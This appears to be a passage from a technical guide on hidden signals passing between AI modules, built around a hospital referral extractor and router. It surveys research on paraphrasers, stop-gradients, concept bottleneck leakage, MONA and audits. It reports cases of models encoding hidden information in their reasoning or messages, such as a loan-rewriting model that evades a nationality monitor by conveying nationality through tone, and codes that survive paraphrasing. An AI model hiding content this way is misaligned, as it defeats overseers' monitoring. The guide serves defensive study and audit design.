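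The gap is better evidence than sensitivity to noise, because training with noise should reduce that sensitivity whatever else happens. Adding noise cut the gap by two-thirds on the video game images and by 44% on the aerial photographs. Part of the larger cut on the video game images may be due to weighting, because the standard system gave the round trip two to three times as much weight there as the system with noise did. The weights were equal on the aerial photographs. The gap did not fall to zero in either case, so some hidden content probably remained. The researchers say the version with the extra discriminator still tended to hide road markings.

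The maps also became slightly more accurate. In a third test, the system translated pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another, and adding noise lowered the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. Each picture had exactly one correct counterpart, so the specified content left nothing out, but the standard system still hid a signal. Bashkirova and colleagues found this surprising. It suggests that training can produce hidden content even when the specification has no gap, and that this may happen because a hidden signal is easier to learn than the intended translation.

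Noise works on the confidence field in the same way. Suppose a program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each confidence value, and the extractor uses 0.81 to signal the routine list and 0.82 to signal the two-week clinic. A router choosing between the two queues would be right only 54% of the time. If it could request the same record 100 times and average the results, it would be right 84% of the time. The program must therefore draw the noise once for each record and reuse it. A code that used 0.6 and 0.9 would still work almost perfectly, but, as with rounded values, a calibration test would soon expose it. The urgency field is harder to protect, because noise large enough to hide a one-point difference would also misstate how sick the patient is.

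### Measuring what survives in text

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt, in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, made the first careful measurement of how much hidden content a paraphraser removes from text. Their concern was a language model that writes out its reasoning and then reads it to reach an answer, which makes the model both sender and receiver. The measurement had four steps:

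1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of n bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder tries to recover the string from the rewritten answer.
4. A language model judges the quality of the answer before and after rewriting.

If the decoder recovers the whole string in a fraction f of cases and learns nothing in the others, the average number of bits that get through is

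C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For a 30-bit string recovered 5% of the time, C is about 1.2 bits. The formula counts partly recovered strings as failures, so it tends to underestimate C, but two other estimation methods gave similar results.

The researchers built the encoders and decoders themselves, as programs that could call language models, rather than waiting for a model to learn to hide information. This let them test the paraphraser against codes at least as good as those a model of the time might have found. They used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser, usually for answers from the stronger GPT-4, because they wanted one too weak to recognise a code and reproduce it in the paraphrase.

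Several codes carried multiple bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer, or at most 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the codes that damaged the answers most still carried more than 1 bit.

Rewriting had little effect on the quality of answers to mathematics questions. When GPT-3.5 rewrote GPT-4's answers, they kept nearly all of their advantage over GPT-3.5's own, so a weaker model can pass on reasoning that it could not have produced. On open-ended requests, rewriting lowered performance by 8%, even though these answers contained no hidden string. Wording matters more to the value of an open-ended answer than to a mathematics solution, which rests on a few steps that can be expressed in many ways.

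Two bits per answer would be little help to a model working through a long calculation, but they are enough to choose among four queues. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 200-character note would carry about 0.6 bits, and marking the remote practice's letters takes about 0.3 bits on average. If that rate holds for such short messages, which is uncertain, rewriting the notes would stop the extractor from naming the queue through their wording, but might not stop it from marking one practice.

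Roger and Greenblatt also identified content that a paraphraser cannot remove. The choice of example to illustrate an abstract idea can carry information, and a weak paraphraser may be unable to think of another one that fits. In code, a paraphraser that does not understand the program cannot tell whether two steps are interchangeable, so it has to leave them in order. They suggest penalising the sender for text that is hard to rewrite, such as an unusual example where a standard one would do.

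Since then, researchers have mostly asked whether models rely on the wording of their reasoning in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* reported in 2025 that training a model on reworded versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did not degrade its performance, which is some evidence that the wording held nothing important. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a similar result for Anthropic's Mythos model but consider it unclear how far current models tolerate rewording. Such results do little to rule out a code in the content. Anwar and colleagues point out that some codes survive rewriting, so performance would hold up even if the reasoning contained such a code.

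Sheffield and colleagues describe a stronger kind of rewriting that would replace anything without a clear meaning to a person. If a text contained a 20-digit number that did not follow from anything else, the paraphraser would substitute a random one. This would still leave consistent swaps of meaning, such as writing "good" for "bad". The researchers doubt that a model would develop an elaborate system of such swaps by chance, but simple ones do occur. In the translation game, the pair came to use "punk" for "child". A reversed urgency scale would also pass through any faithful paraphraser.

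### Rewriting after training and during it

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that developers would build the paraphraser after freezing the sender's weights, and they excluded codes aimed at the weaknesses of a particular paraphraser. Their figures therefore apply to a paraphraser added to a finished system.

A paraphraser added after joint training breaks any code in the wording that the modules learned during that training. Performance may then fall, either because the receiver relied on the code or because the paraphraser damaged the content. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) uses such a drop as a diagnostic measure. The drawback for the hospital is that it would have tuned a router on one style of note and then given it another.

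If the paraphraser is present throughout joint training, the sender and receiver learn to communicate through it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that this could prevent language drift, because the outcome metric falls once messages become too strange for the paraphraser to reword accurately. A code that depends on exact wording also doesn't improve the metric, just as a faint texture helped F little once the researchers added noise.

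But training then rewards the marks that survive rewriting. Suppose the extractor could mark the remote practice's letters in either of two ways, one of which survives 10% of rewrites and the other 40%. If a surviving mark raises the chance of the right queue by 50 percentage points, the first adds 5 points to the average score on these letters and the second adds 20. Neither mark lowers the score in any other way, so training favours the second. It would favour a mark made through the choice of facts even more, because that survives every rewrite.

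The roadmap cites experiments by Mathew and colleagues in which two language models still exchanged hidden messages despite being trained against a paraphraser meant to suppress them. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting disrupted an established private convention among language-model agents but did not prevent a new one from forming.

Bashkirova and colleagues' results are more favourable, although their noise was also present throughout training. Part of the reason may be that random noise disturbs every faint pattern in an image, whereas a paraphraser leaves many features of a text unchanged. CycleGAN's training also did not reward hiding information. An extractor tuned for queue accuracy is closer to that situation than to models trained to defeat a paraphraser, so it might adapt more slowly or stop at a weaker code, but no experiment described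 here has measured this for text.

The roadmap suggests two ways to keep the optimizer from adapting to a paraphraser. Developers can train without a paraphraser and add one at deployment. If performance holds, they have some assurance that the system does not depend on the exact wording of its messages. Or they can train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, in the hope that a code fitted to the first will not survive the second. This second method could remove marks that survive because of how one particular model paraphrases. It would not remove a code carried by the choice of facts, since every faithful paraphraser keeps the facts. The roadmap notes that few of the techniques it lists have been tested empirically.

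If modules exchange several messages, every message needs to be rewritten. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model whose text is only occasionally rewritten could do a long stretch of hidden reasoning and then state the result in plain words. The rewrite would destroy the hidden steps but keep their conclusion. If the router may ask the extractor questions, the paraphraser has to rewrite each question and each answer before the other module reads it.

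### Faults of the paraphraser

A paraphraser can change the facts. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, reword simple sentences under strict instructions to preserve the meaning, and used a second model to discard unfaithful versions. A third model then rejected about 2% of the sentences that had passed. If paraphrasing altered the facts in 2% of notes at a hospital that receives 500 letters a day, the router would read ten altered notes daily. A note also packs several facts into 200 characters, so the paraphraser could make more mistakes than in a single sentence.

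Paraphrasing can easily lose precision. For example, "Potassium 6.1 this morning" might become "raised potassium", which no longer shows the router that the patient needs treatment today. The developers could require the paraphraser to copy all numbers exactly, but then any code hidden in the numbers would also get through. The paraphraser never sees the letter, so it cannot check whether 6.1 is the patient's result.

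Paraphrasing also tends to remove expressions of doubt. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that rewording a model's reasoning removed phrases in which the model questioned its own steps. Those phrases often led the model to catch an error, and without them its reasoning became shorter but less accurate. In a referral, "chest pain, possibly muscular" could become "muscular chest pain", and a patient with a heart condition might be put on the routine list.

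The paraphraser also adds its own wording. In the same experiments, Gisler and colleagues told the paraphrasing model that it loved dolphins and had it reword sentences unrelated to animals. They trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the results. This copy named the dolphin as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on rewordings from a model without that instruction. The difference was 11 points for eagles and under 4 points for three other animals. Sentences that insulted dolphins had almost the same effect, with a difference of 18 points.

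This is the same effect as subliminal learning, but it occurs through faithful English instead of lists of numbers. It would not affect a router that only reads the notes, but if a hospital trained its next extractor on the rewritten notes, that extractor might pick up the paraphraser's preferences. Gisler and colleagues tested only one model, so the effect might be weaker between different models.

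Choosing a paraphraser involves a compromise. A weak model may miss an important distinction or be unable to express it, and it falls further behind as the sender improves. A strong model makes fewer mistakes but is more likely to recognise a code. Sheffield and colleagues add that a copy of the sender, if it shared the sender's hidden aims, might deliberately help the code through. There is much less evidence for such concealment than for accidental drift.

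The expense of rewriting depends on where it happens. Roger and Greenblatt calculated that, at October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's answers added 5% to the price but 50% to the waiting time. Frequent rewriting inside a single model's reasoning is far more expensive, because the model has to reprocess the changed text instead of reusing its stored computations. Between separate modules, this reprocessing hardly matters because the router has to read the note anyway, so the hospital pays for one extra short model call per letter.

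Finally, developers have to keep the paraphraser outside the outcome reward. If they trained it on queue accuracy too, it would become another sender and learn to preserve any mark that helped the router. An experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows how much the reward matters. They started with a model that had learned to reason in code words, and trained two paraphrasers to rewrite its reasoning. They rewarded both for task performance and for leaving the model's answers unchanged. They also rewarded one of them when an outside model could make as much use of the text as the original model could. Only this paraphraser made the reasoning much more useful to the outside model while keeping it useful to the original, and it did so by stating the hidden content explicitly. In the referral system, the equivalent would be a plain note that the letter comes from the remote practice.

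The paraphraser's instructions need to be frozen along with its weights. Otherwise, an optimizer that rewrites prompts to raise the final score could add an instruction to "keep the original phrasing where possible", and the codes would return. Codes can also get through if the hospital tries five paraphrasers and keeps the one with the best queue accuracy, since that may be the one that removes the least of the code. The hospital should instead compare them on how well nurses think the rewritten notes match the originals.

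## Stop-gradients and separate training

Developers can try to train the extractor, like the paraphraser, without the outcome reward, using only the clinical labels that nurses gave to past letters. The extractor's weights would then change in response to its own mistakes about urgency, but not the router's mistakes about queues. If gradients can flow from the router back to the extractor, a stop-gradient between the two modules blocks them.

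### The term a stop-gradient removes

Call the letter x, the extractor's weights θ and the router's weights φ. The extractor writes a record m = g(x; θ), and the router predicts a queue ŷ = f(m; φ). The content error C measures how far the record is from the nurses' labels, and the queue error Q measures how far the predicted queue is from the correct one. Joint training minimises

λC + Q

where λ sets the weight of the nurses' labels. By the chain rule, the gradient for the router is

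(∂Q/∂ŷ)(∂ŷ/∂φ)

and the gradient for the extractor is

λ(∂C/∂m)(∂m/∂θ) + (∂Q/∂ŷ)(∂ŷ/∂m)(∂m/∂θ)

The first term of the extractor's gradient trains it to match the record to the nurses' labels. The second term creates the outcome pressure, because it is the gradient of the queue error, backpropagated through the prediction and the record to the extractor's weights. A stop-gradient passes the record to the router unchanged but makes the training program treat it as a constant, which sets the second term to zero without affecting the router's gradient.

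For example, suppose that the urgency can take any value between 1 and 5 during training, and that nurses gave a letter from the remote practice a 2. The content error is (m − 2)², and the queue error falls by 0.3 for each extra point of urgency. Joint training settles where the two pressures balance:

2λ(m − 2) = 0.3, so m = 2 + 0.15/λ

The extractor outputs 2.15 when λ = 1 and 3.5 when λ = 0.1. Increasing λ, the weight on the nurses' labels, shrinks the distortion but never removes it. With a stop-gradient, the extractor outputs 2 whatever the value of λ.

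The router can still learn to use any pattern the records happen to contain. Even without a gradient between the two modules, a shared reward can reshape the records, and so can developers who choose among finished extractors based on queue accuracy.

### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck model

Concept bottleneck models allow a direct comparison, because researchers have trained the same two parts with and without the gradient between them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes three training regimes:

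- Independent training: the first part learns to predict the labelled concepts, and the second part learns to predict the outcome from the true concepts.
- Sequential training: the first part learns in the same way. Its weights are then fixed, and the second part learns from its predictions.
- Joint training: both parts learn at once, on a weighted sum of the concept error and the outcome error.

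In all three regimes, the finished second part takes the first part's predictions as input. For the first part, sequential training is equivalent to a stop-gradient. Independent training separates the parts further, because the second part never trains on the first part's output. In the hospital, this would mean training the router on records that nurses had filled in. Koh and colleagues found that all three regimes predicted the outcome about as well as an ordinary network without concepts, so the barrier reduced accuracy only slightly on their data.

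In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested whether the concepts limited what passed between the two parts. They used 36,369 knee X-rays, ten clinical concepts and a grade for arthritis severity. For each concept, they trained models that could pass on only that concept, and compared them with a predictor that received its true value. The table gives the typical error in the predicted grade (the root mean square error), with the single-concept results averaged over the ten concepts.

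| Training | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given the true values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Under joint training, a single concept worked almost as well as all ten. The lowest joint error, 0.44, came from a concept whose true value was among the least useful for predicting the grade, with an error of 0.80. The first part evidently encoded the grade in the concept's number. The strength of the effect depends on λ, which Margeloiu and colleagues kept at its value from the original experiments.

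The paper describes the errors under sequential and independent training as similar to those from the true concepts. But the sequential error was lower than the true-concept error for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the other. The differences were small, at most 0.09, but they suggest that the second part learned something extra from the first part's predictions, even though the first part was trained without grades.

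Another test used photographs of 200 bird species. The researchers traced which parts of a photograph affected the concept "wing pattern" and found that the whole bird did, under both joint and independent training. They caution that their tracing methods may not suit such models. Another possible explanation is that every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so the first part may have learned to recognise the species and report its usual wing pattern. A stop-gradient cannot prevent this, because the information about the outcome comes in through the concept labels.

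### Leakage from a part that never saw the task

A much clearer case comes from Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took a set of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every 4 and every 5. Then they trained a concept bottleneck model sequentially:

1. The first part learned two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was always no.
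2. The researchers froze the first part.
3. The second part learned to tell whether a digit was odd or even from the two probabilities that the first part gave.

The true concept values were the same for every image, so they carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A predictor that received only those values would be right 50% of the time. The second part was right 69% of the time, which implies a surplus of at least 0.11 bits per image.

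The information comes from the way a classifier forms a probability. It first computes a score a, which is positive if the concept seems present and negative if it seems absent, and then converts the score:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

A yes-or-no answer would reveal only the sign of a. The probability reveals its exact value, because anyone can reverse the conversion:

a = ln(p / (1 − p))

The score measures how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no, and images of different digits tend to be at different distances. In this experiment, the "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. Training did not reward the first part for reporting this position, but it could not compute a probability without revealing some of it.

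An extractor trained only on clinical labels would have the same problem if it reported a probability for each body system. For a letter about a skin rash, it might give the heart a probability of 0.01 if the letter was typed and 0.02 if it was faxed. Both figures mean that the letter is not about the heart, but a router could use the difference to tell whether the letter was faxed.

Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that the concepts did not have to be meaningful. They drew random boundaries through the space of images and used each one as a concept, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The task was to classify the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 as odd or even.

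| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The extra accuracy from the probabilities reflects surplus information, but the accuracy from the yes-or-no values does not if those values are correct, because they are then exactly what the specification asks for. A receiver can still infer a lot about the digit from 100 correct but irrelevant facts about an image. The router does something similar when it uses an honest confidence value to recognise a fax, and no restriction on the sender's training would prevent this.

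### What binary concepts change

Rounding each probability to yes or no removes the distance from the boundary. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) repeated the parity test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. The second part was right 67.3% of the time with probabilities and 50.5% with rounded values, which is close to chance, so rounding removed the leak.

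Rounding probabilities also removes information about uncertainty. In one of the artificial datasets, the concept was impossible to determine for one class of points and easy for the rest, so uncertainty identified the class. Accuracy was 99.7% with probabilities and 51.9% with rounded values. In the referral system, a router may have good reason to send unclear letters for same-day assessment, but it can do so only if its input shows which letters are unclear.

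Lockhart and colleagues suggest a compromise. They run the first part many times, switching off a different random set of its neurons each time, then round each answer and pass on the average. This gave 95.2% accuracy on the dataset where doubt mattered and stayed at chance, 50.2%, on the parity test. Rounding has to come first, because averaging the unrounded probabilities brought parity accuracy back up to 64.9%. The method failed to convey subtler doubt. On a dataset where the concept was only slightly ambiguous for one class, it reached 59.5%, compared with 99.5% for ordinary probabilities, though leakage may account for part of the 99.5%.

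Independent training with binary concepts closes both routes. The first part is not trained to encode the outcome, and the second part is not trained on the first part's outputs, so it cannot learn their quirks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats such models as free of leakage by construction and reports no measured leakage significantly different from zero. The first part's errors can still vary with the outcome. If the extractor tends to overrate the urgency of faxed letters, its whole-number ratings carry some information about whether a letter was faxed, although a router trained on nurses' records could not have learned that pattern.

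*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models (2025)* proposes a different restriction, in which the model also predicts each internal value from the concept it stands for. If that prediction succeeds, little else can affect the value, which amounts to reducing H(M|S), the sender's free choice.

### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues tested what makes leakage worse by training joint models on three artificial datasets and two real ones (photographs of birds and of skin lesions). They varied one feature at a time and measured how much more information the predicted concepts contained about the label, and about one another, than the true concepts did.

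The first cause was a low λ, which gives the concept labels little weight. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. When λ exceeded about 10, training favoured the concepts so heavily that the models often learned the task poorly.

Leakage also increased when the message format could carry more information than the concept needed. For yes-or-no concepts, raw scores leaked more than probabilities, and raising λ did less to reduce the leakage. Concept embedding models are an extreme case because they pass on a vector of numbers for each concept. Parisini and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues that such models kept essentially the same accuracy on the bird photographs with up to 90% of the labelled concepts removed.

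Missing concepts also caused leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, and a high λ did not generally prevent it. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so joint training may lead the model to encode signs of spread in a feature such as tumour grade.

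Adding a spare field does not reliably fix this. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. They labelled only two of the concepts and trained the model jointly. It separated "yes" from "no" almost perfectly, scoring 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network given the true values of the two labelled concepts scored 0.875. When they added a third, unlabelled field, the model did not consistently encode the missing concept there, and the two labelled fields still carried information about it. The hospital would therefore do better to add a labelled field for the referring practice than to add a blank one and hope the extractor uses it for that.

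The last cause of leakage was a second part too simple for the task. When the label depended non-linearly on the concepts but the second part could only compute a weighted sum of them, leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons, because the first part had started to do calculations that the second part could not.

A receiver should be capable enough to work out the result from the specified content, but should have no way to bypass that content. Subramanian and colleagues found that their simplest `count` module produced the most faithful messages, which seems to conflict with the need for a capable receiver. But the simple module was still capable enough for its job, and their flexible module could bypass the messages.

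A stop-gradient deals well with two of these causes. A low weight on the concept labels and an overly simple receiver distort the messages only through the outcome term in the sender's gradient, which the stop-gradient removes. The other two causes remain. When there is a gap in the concepts, the receiver can still benefit from extra information in the messages, and a format that can carry more than the concept, such as a probability, may supply some by accident, as it did in the parity test.

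### A reward that both modules share

Modules can develop a code even when no gradient passes between them. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two methods of training agents, with and without gradients passing between them. The agents started without a language and had to invent one to earn a shared reward.

In reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL, each agent treats sending a message as another action and learns by trial and error which messages tend to precede a high reward. No gradient passes between agents. In differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL, agents exchange continuous numbers during training, and the gradient of the receiver's error passes back through those numbers to the sender. After training, the program rounds each number to 0 or 1.

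One of the tasks was a riddle in which a warden takes one randomly chosen prisoner each day to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can set the switch and can announce that everyone has now visited the room. All the prisoners gain a point if the announcement is true and lose one if it is false. The switch is their only means of communication, so a message is a single bit.

With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 games, and DIAL found it faster when the agents shared one set of weights. With four prisoners, RIAL agents with separate weights did no better than agents that could not communicate. RIAL also failed on a harder task in which two agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they saw, one bit at a time, while DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits.

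Foerster and colleagues explain the difference with a smaller game. One agent sees a bit and sends a message, and the other sees its own bit, reads the message and acts. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on both bits and the action. Until the receiver has learned to use the message, every message earns an average reward of zero, so the sender cannot learn by trial and error which one to prefer. The gradient in DIAL also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so it does not average out to zero.

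Blocking the gradient therefore made a code harder to find, and sometimes training failed to find one. The hospital should not rely on this, because its router already responds to the urgency field. If the extractor tries a 4 for the remote practice, its reward will rise at once. In natural language autoencoders, no gradient flows from the reconstructor to the verbalizer, but the reward alone changed the descriptions considerably.

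The DIAL experiments also suggest caution about using noise as a defence, because agents can adapt their messages to withstand it. Foerster and colleagues added noise to the messages throughout training, which limited how much information each message could carry. The agents responded by pushing their messages toward two widely separated values that the noise could not blur together. Without noise, the values clustered in the middle of the range.

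### Selection among finished versions

Developers can also reintroduce optimization for the outcome after training, by keeping the versions that score best on it. In the first experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error in the current round, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Training only on the current error doesn't reward the learner for accepting a larger error now to reduce a later one.

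Their second experiment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns one point more in the next. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 points per round, and one that always defects gets −½. Each learner was trained only on the current round's reward, so it should defect.

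Trained individually, the short-sighted learners almost always behaved as intended in both experiments. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often cooperated and made the deliberately wrong prediction. Their individual training still did not reward either behaviour, but learners that happened to behave this way scored better and were copied.

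The effect was stronger in larger populations, which were more likely to contain such a learner, and with shorter intervals, because selection happened more often. Cooperation spread even when selection took place after every round, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too and is already receiving the benefit.

The researchers tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This brought unwanted behaviour close to its original level in both experiments, although cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and selection after every round. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where learners predicted what readers would click on. There, selection for accuracy changed readers' interests faster and drove away some types of reader sooner.

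None of these learners sent messages to another module, but a stop-gradient has the same weakness as short-sighted training. It removes the incentive from one learning process but doesn't affect a selection process around it. For an artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues trained two versions of a first part on concept labels alone, with different output functions. The true concepts predicted the task label 74.5% of the time. The second part reached 89.5% accuracy with one version and 95.9% with the other, so a developer who chose by outcome would pick the version that leaked more.

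Choosing an extractor by queue accuracy favors accidental quirks more strongly when there are more candidates. Suppose these quirks make queue accuracy vary between extractors in a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On average, the best of ten extractors would be 0.8 points above the mean, and the best of 100 would be 1.3 points above it. A single choice can only pick from quirks that already exist, whereas population-based training copies the winners, varies them and selects again. The hospital could avoid this selection pressure by choosing its extractor on agreement with nurses' labels and checking queue accuracy only afterwards.

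### Local rewards

Developers may still want each module to improve by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward for each module's own work. The source of this reward determines whether outcome pressure returns. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, derive it from the outcome metric. Their method gives every module a local reward function, a language model that reads the module's input and output and returns a score. It learns to give these scores as follows:

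1. Run the system as far as the module in question.
2. Sample two different outputs from that module.
3. Run the later modules on each output, several times if their behaviour varies, and average the final scores.
4. Train the local reward function to give a higher score to the output with the better average.

The method then optimizes the module for its local reward by rewriting its prompt, training its weights or changing its settings. It keeps a change only if the whole system's score improves on a small validation set. Because each change can alter what works best in other modules, the method also updates the local reward functions with new comparisons.

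Across five systems, including ones for product recommendation and medical questions, the method beat the best alternative by 11.92% on average. It was the only method tested that improved all five. Given two outputs, the local reward functions picked the one with the better final result 78% of the time, compared with about half the time for a language model judging from examples.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the output that maximises the local reward also maximises the final score. The method is designed to achieve this, so the local reward offers no protection against repurposing. If an urgency of 4 sends the remote practice's patients to the right clinic more often than a 2 does, the 4 will get the better average in step 3, and the local reward function will be trained to score it higher. The researchers saw a harmless version of this in a question-answering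 system. The final metric gave higher scores to concise answers, the local reward function came to score short outputs higher, and the optimised prompt included an instruction to keep the module's output short.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, takes the opposite approach. In a system with two steps, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the first step on r₁ + r₂, the sum of both steps' rewards, while MONA trains it on r₁ alone. To make the first step useful for the second, r₁ can include an overseer's approval, a judgment of how helpful the step is likely to be. The overseer must judge this without seeing what happens next.

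MONA was tested on the loan task that Anwar and colleagues later used. In this task, a model rewrites a loan application and then makes its decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality, although nationality predicts the correct decision better than the applicant's finances do.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's decisions became more accurate than the finances alone would allow, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model was describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, accuracy fell sharply. With MONA, accuracy stayed at about the highest level possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the decision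 reached the rewriting step.

The monitor did not drive the model to conceal nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The model still left it out and conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, which limited what it tried.

MONA also helped when the message was a set of software tests. A model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

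Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is directly relevant to local rewards like those in *Optimas*. They replaced the overseer's approval with a score based on the decision a frozen model made when given the rewritten application. The rewriting step again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. Freezing the receiver prevents it from learning a new code, but a sender can still exploit how the receiver already interprets messages. In the original experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning first found a strategy that required little adaptation in the decision step, and only later found a better one in which both steps changed.

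MONA removes the sender's incentive to set up a later step, but the sender can still exploit the reward for its own step. If nurses approve records that merely look careful, the extractor will learn to produce them. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA needs other methods for such cases, and that it gives up good strategies whose value an overseer cannot foresee.

The overseer's instructions also matter, because in MONA the overseer judges how useful a step will be, not whether a message follows its specification. Nurses who know that the two-week clinic suits the remote practice's patients might approve an urgency of 4 because they expect it to produce the right appointment. They would understand what the number meant, but a doctor who later read the record would think the patient was sicker than the letter indicated. To protect the field's meaning, the hospital would have to ask the nurses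 only whether the urgency matches the clinical facts.

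## Auditing the messages

Nurses who check an urgency rating against the letter are auditing the interface. An audit measures what information the messages carry and how the receiver uses them, and it doesn't change the system.

Most audits would start by reading messages, which can miss surplus information carried by a set of individually acceptable records. For example, an extractor may habitually write 3 for the remote practice when nurses would accept either a 2 or a 3. An auditor can detect this habit only by comparing many records with the practices or queues they belong to.

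Accuracy scores can also fail to reveal that a module relies on something other than a message's specified content. Parisini and colleagues compared two concept bottleneck models trained on the same artificial data. The models predicted concepts with 99.3% and 99.5% accuracy, and labels with 99.0% and 99.1%. The researchers then gave the true concept values to each model's second part, which predicts the label from the concepts. One model still did as well as its design allowed, but the other fell 30 percentage points short because its second part had learned to depend on something else in the predicted values.

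### Checking claims against the source

A useful check of the records against the letters has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of letters, with extra letters from any group that might matter, such as one practice.
2. Have a nurse fill in a record for each letter according to the specification, without seeing the extractor's record or the queue.
3. Compare the two records field by field. Split the note into separate claims, mark each as supported, contradicted or absent from the letter, and list the important facts it omits.
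4. Group the differences by practice and by correct queue.

The nurse must work blind in step 2 because someone who has already seen a 3 may tend to accept it. Step 4 can reveal a pattern across records that are individually acceptable. Suppose that, among letters nurses rate 2, the extractor writes 3 for 60% of those from the remote practice and 20% of the others. Fifty letters of each kind would be enough to rule out chance.

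The comparison does not show what caused the pattern. The extractor might simply be making an error, overrating one practice's letters because its doctors write in an alarming style. Whatever the cause, the nurses would know which field to examine.

### Predicting the outcome twice

To measure how much the records reveal about the queue, auditors can predict it from the records as sent and from what the records should have conveyed:

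1. Set aside letters with known queues that neither module saw in training.
2. Have nurses supply the true fields for each letter.
3. Train one predictor to name the queue from the true fields, and another of the same type to name it from the extractor's records.
4. Test both on letters that neither predictor has seen, and compare their accuracy.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as surplus accuracy:

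Λ = max(A_model − A_best, 0)

A_model is the model's accuracy when it works from its own predicted concepts, and A_best is the accuracy of the best possible predictor working from the true concepts. Computing A_model with the system's own router measures the surplus that the router exploits, while computing it with a newly trained predictor measures the surplus that a receiver could exploit.

The figures in this example are invented. The hospital tests both predictors on 1,000 letters. The predictor that uses the true fields identifies the right queue for 780 letters (78%), and the one that uses the actual records identifies it for 910 (91%).

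Λ = max(0.91 − 0.78, 0) = 0.13

The records therefore have a measured surplus of 13 percentage points.

A weak predictor can make this figure too high or too low. Suppose an urgency of 3 calls for the two-week clinic for a heart complaint and the routine list for a skin complaint, but the predictor can only add up separate contributions from each field. A better predictor might reach 86% from the same true fields, which would reduce the surplus from 13 points to 5. Conversely, a predictor that ignores the last digit of the confidence might reach only 84% from the records, and the hospital would report a surplus of 6 points instead of 13. Auditors should therefore try several kinds of predictor on both the true fields and the records, and keep the best one for each.

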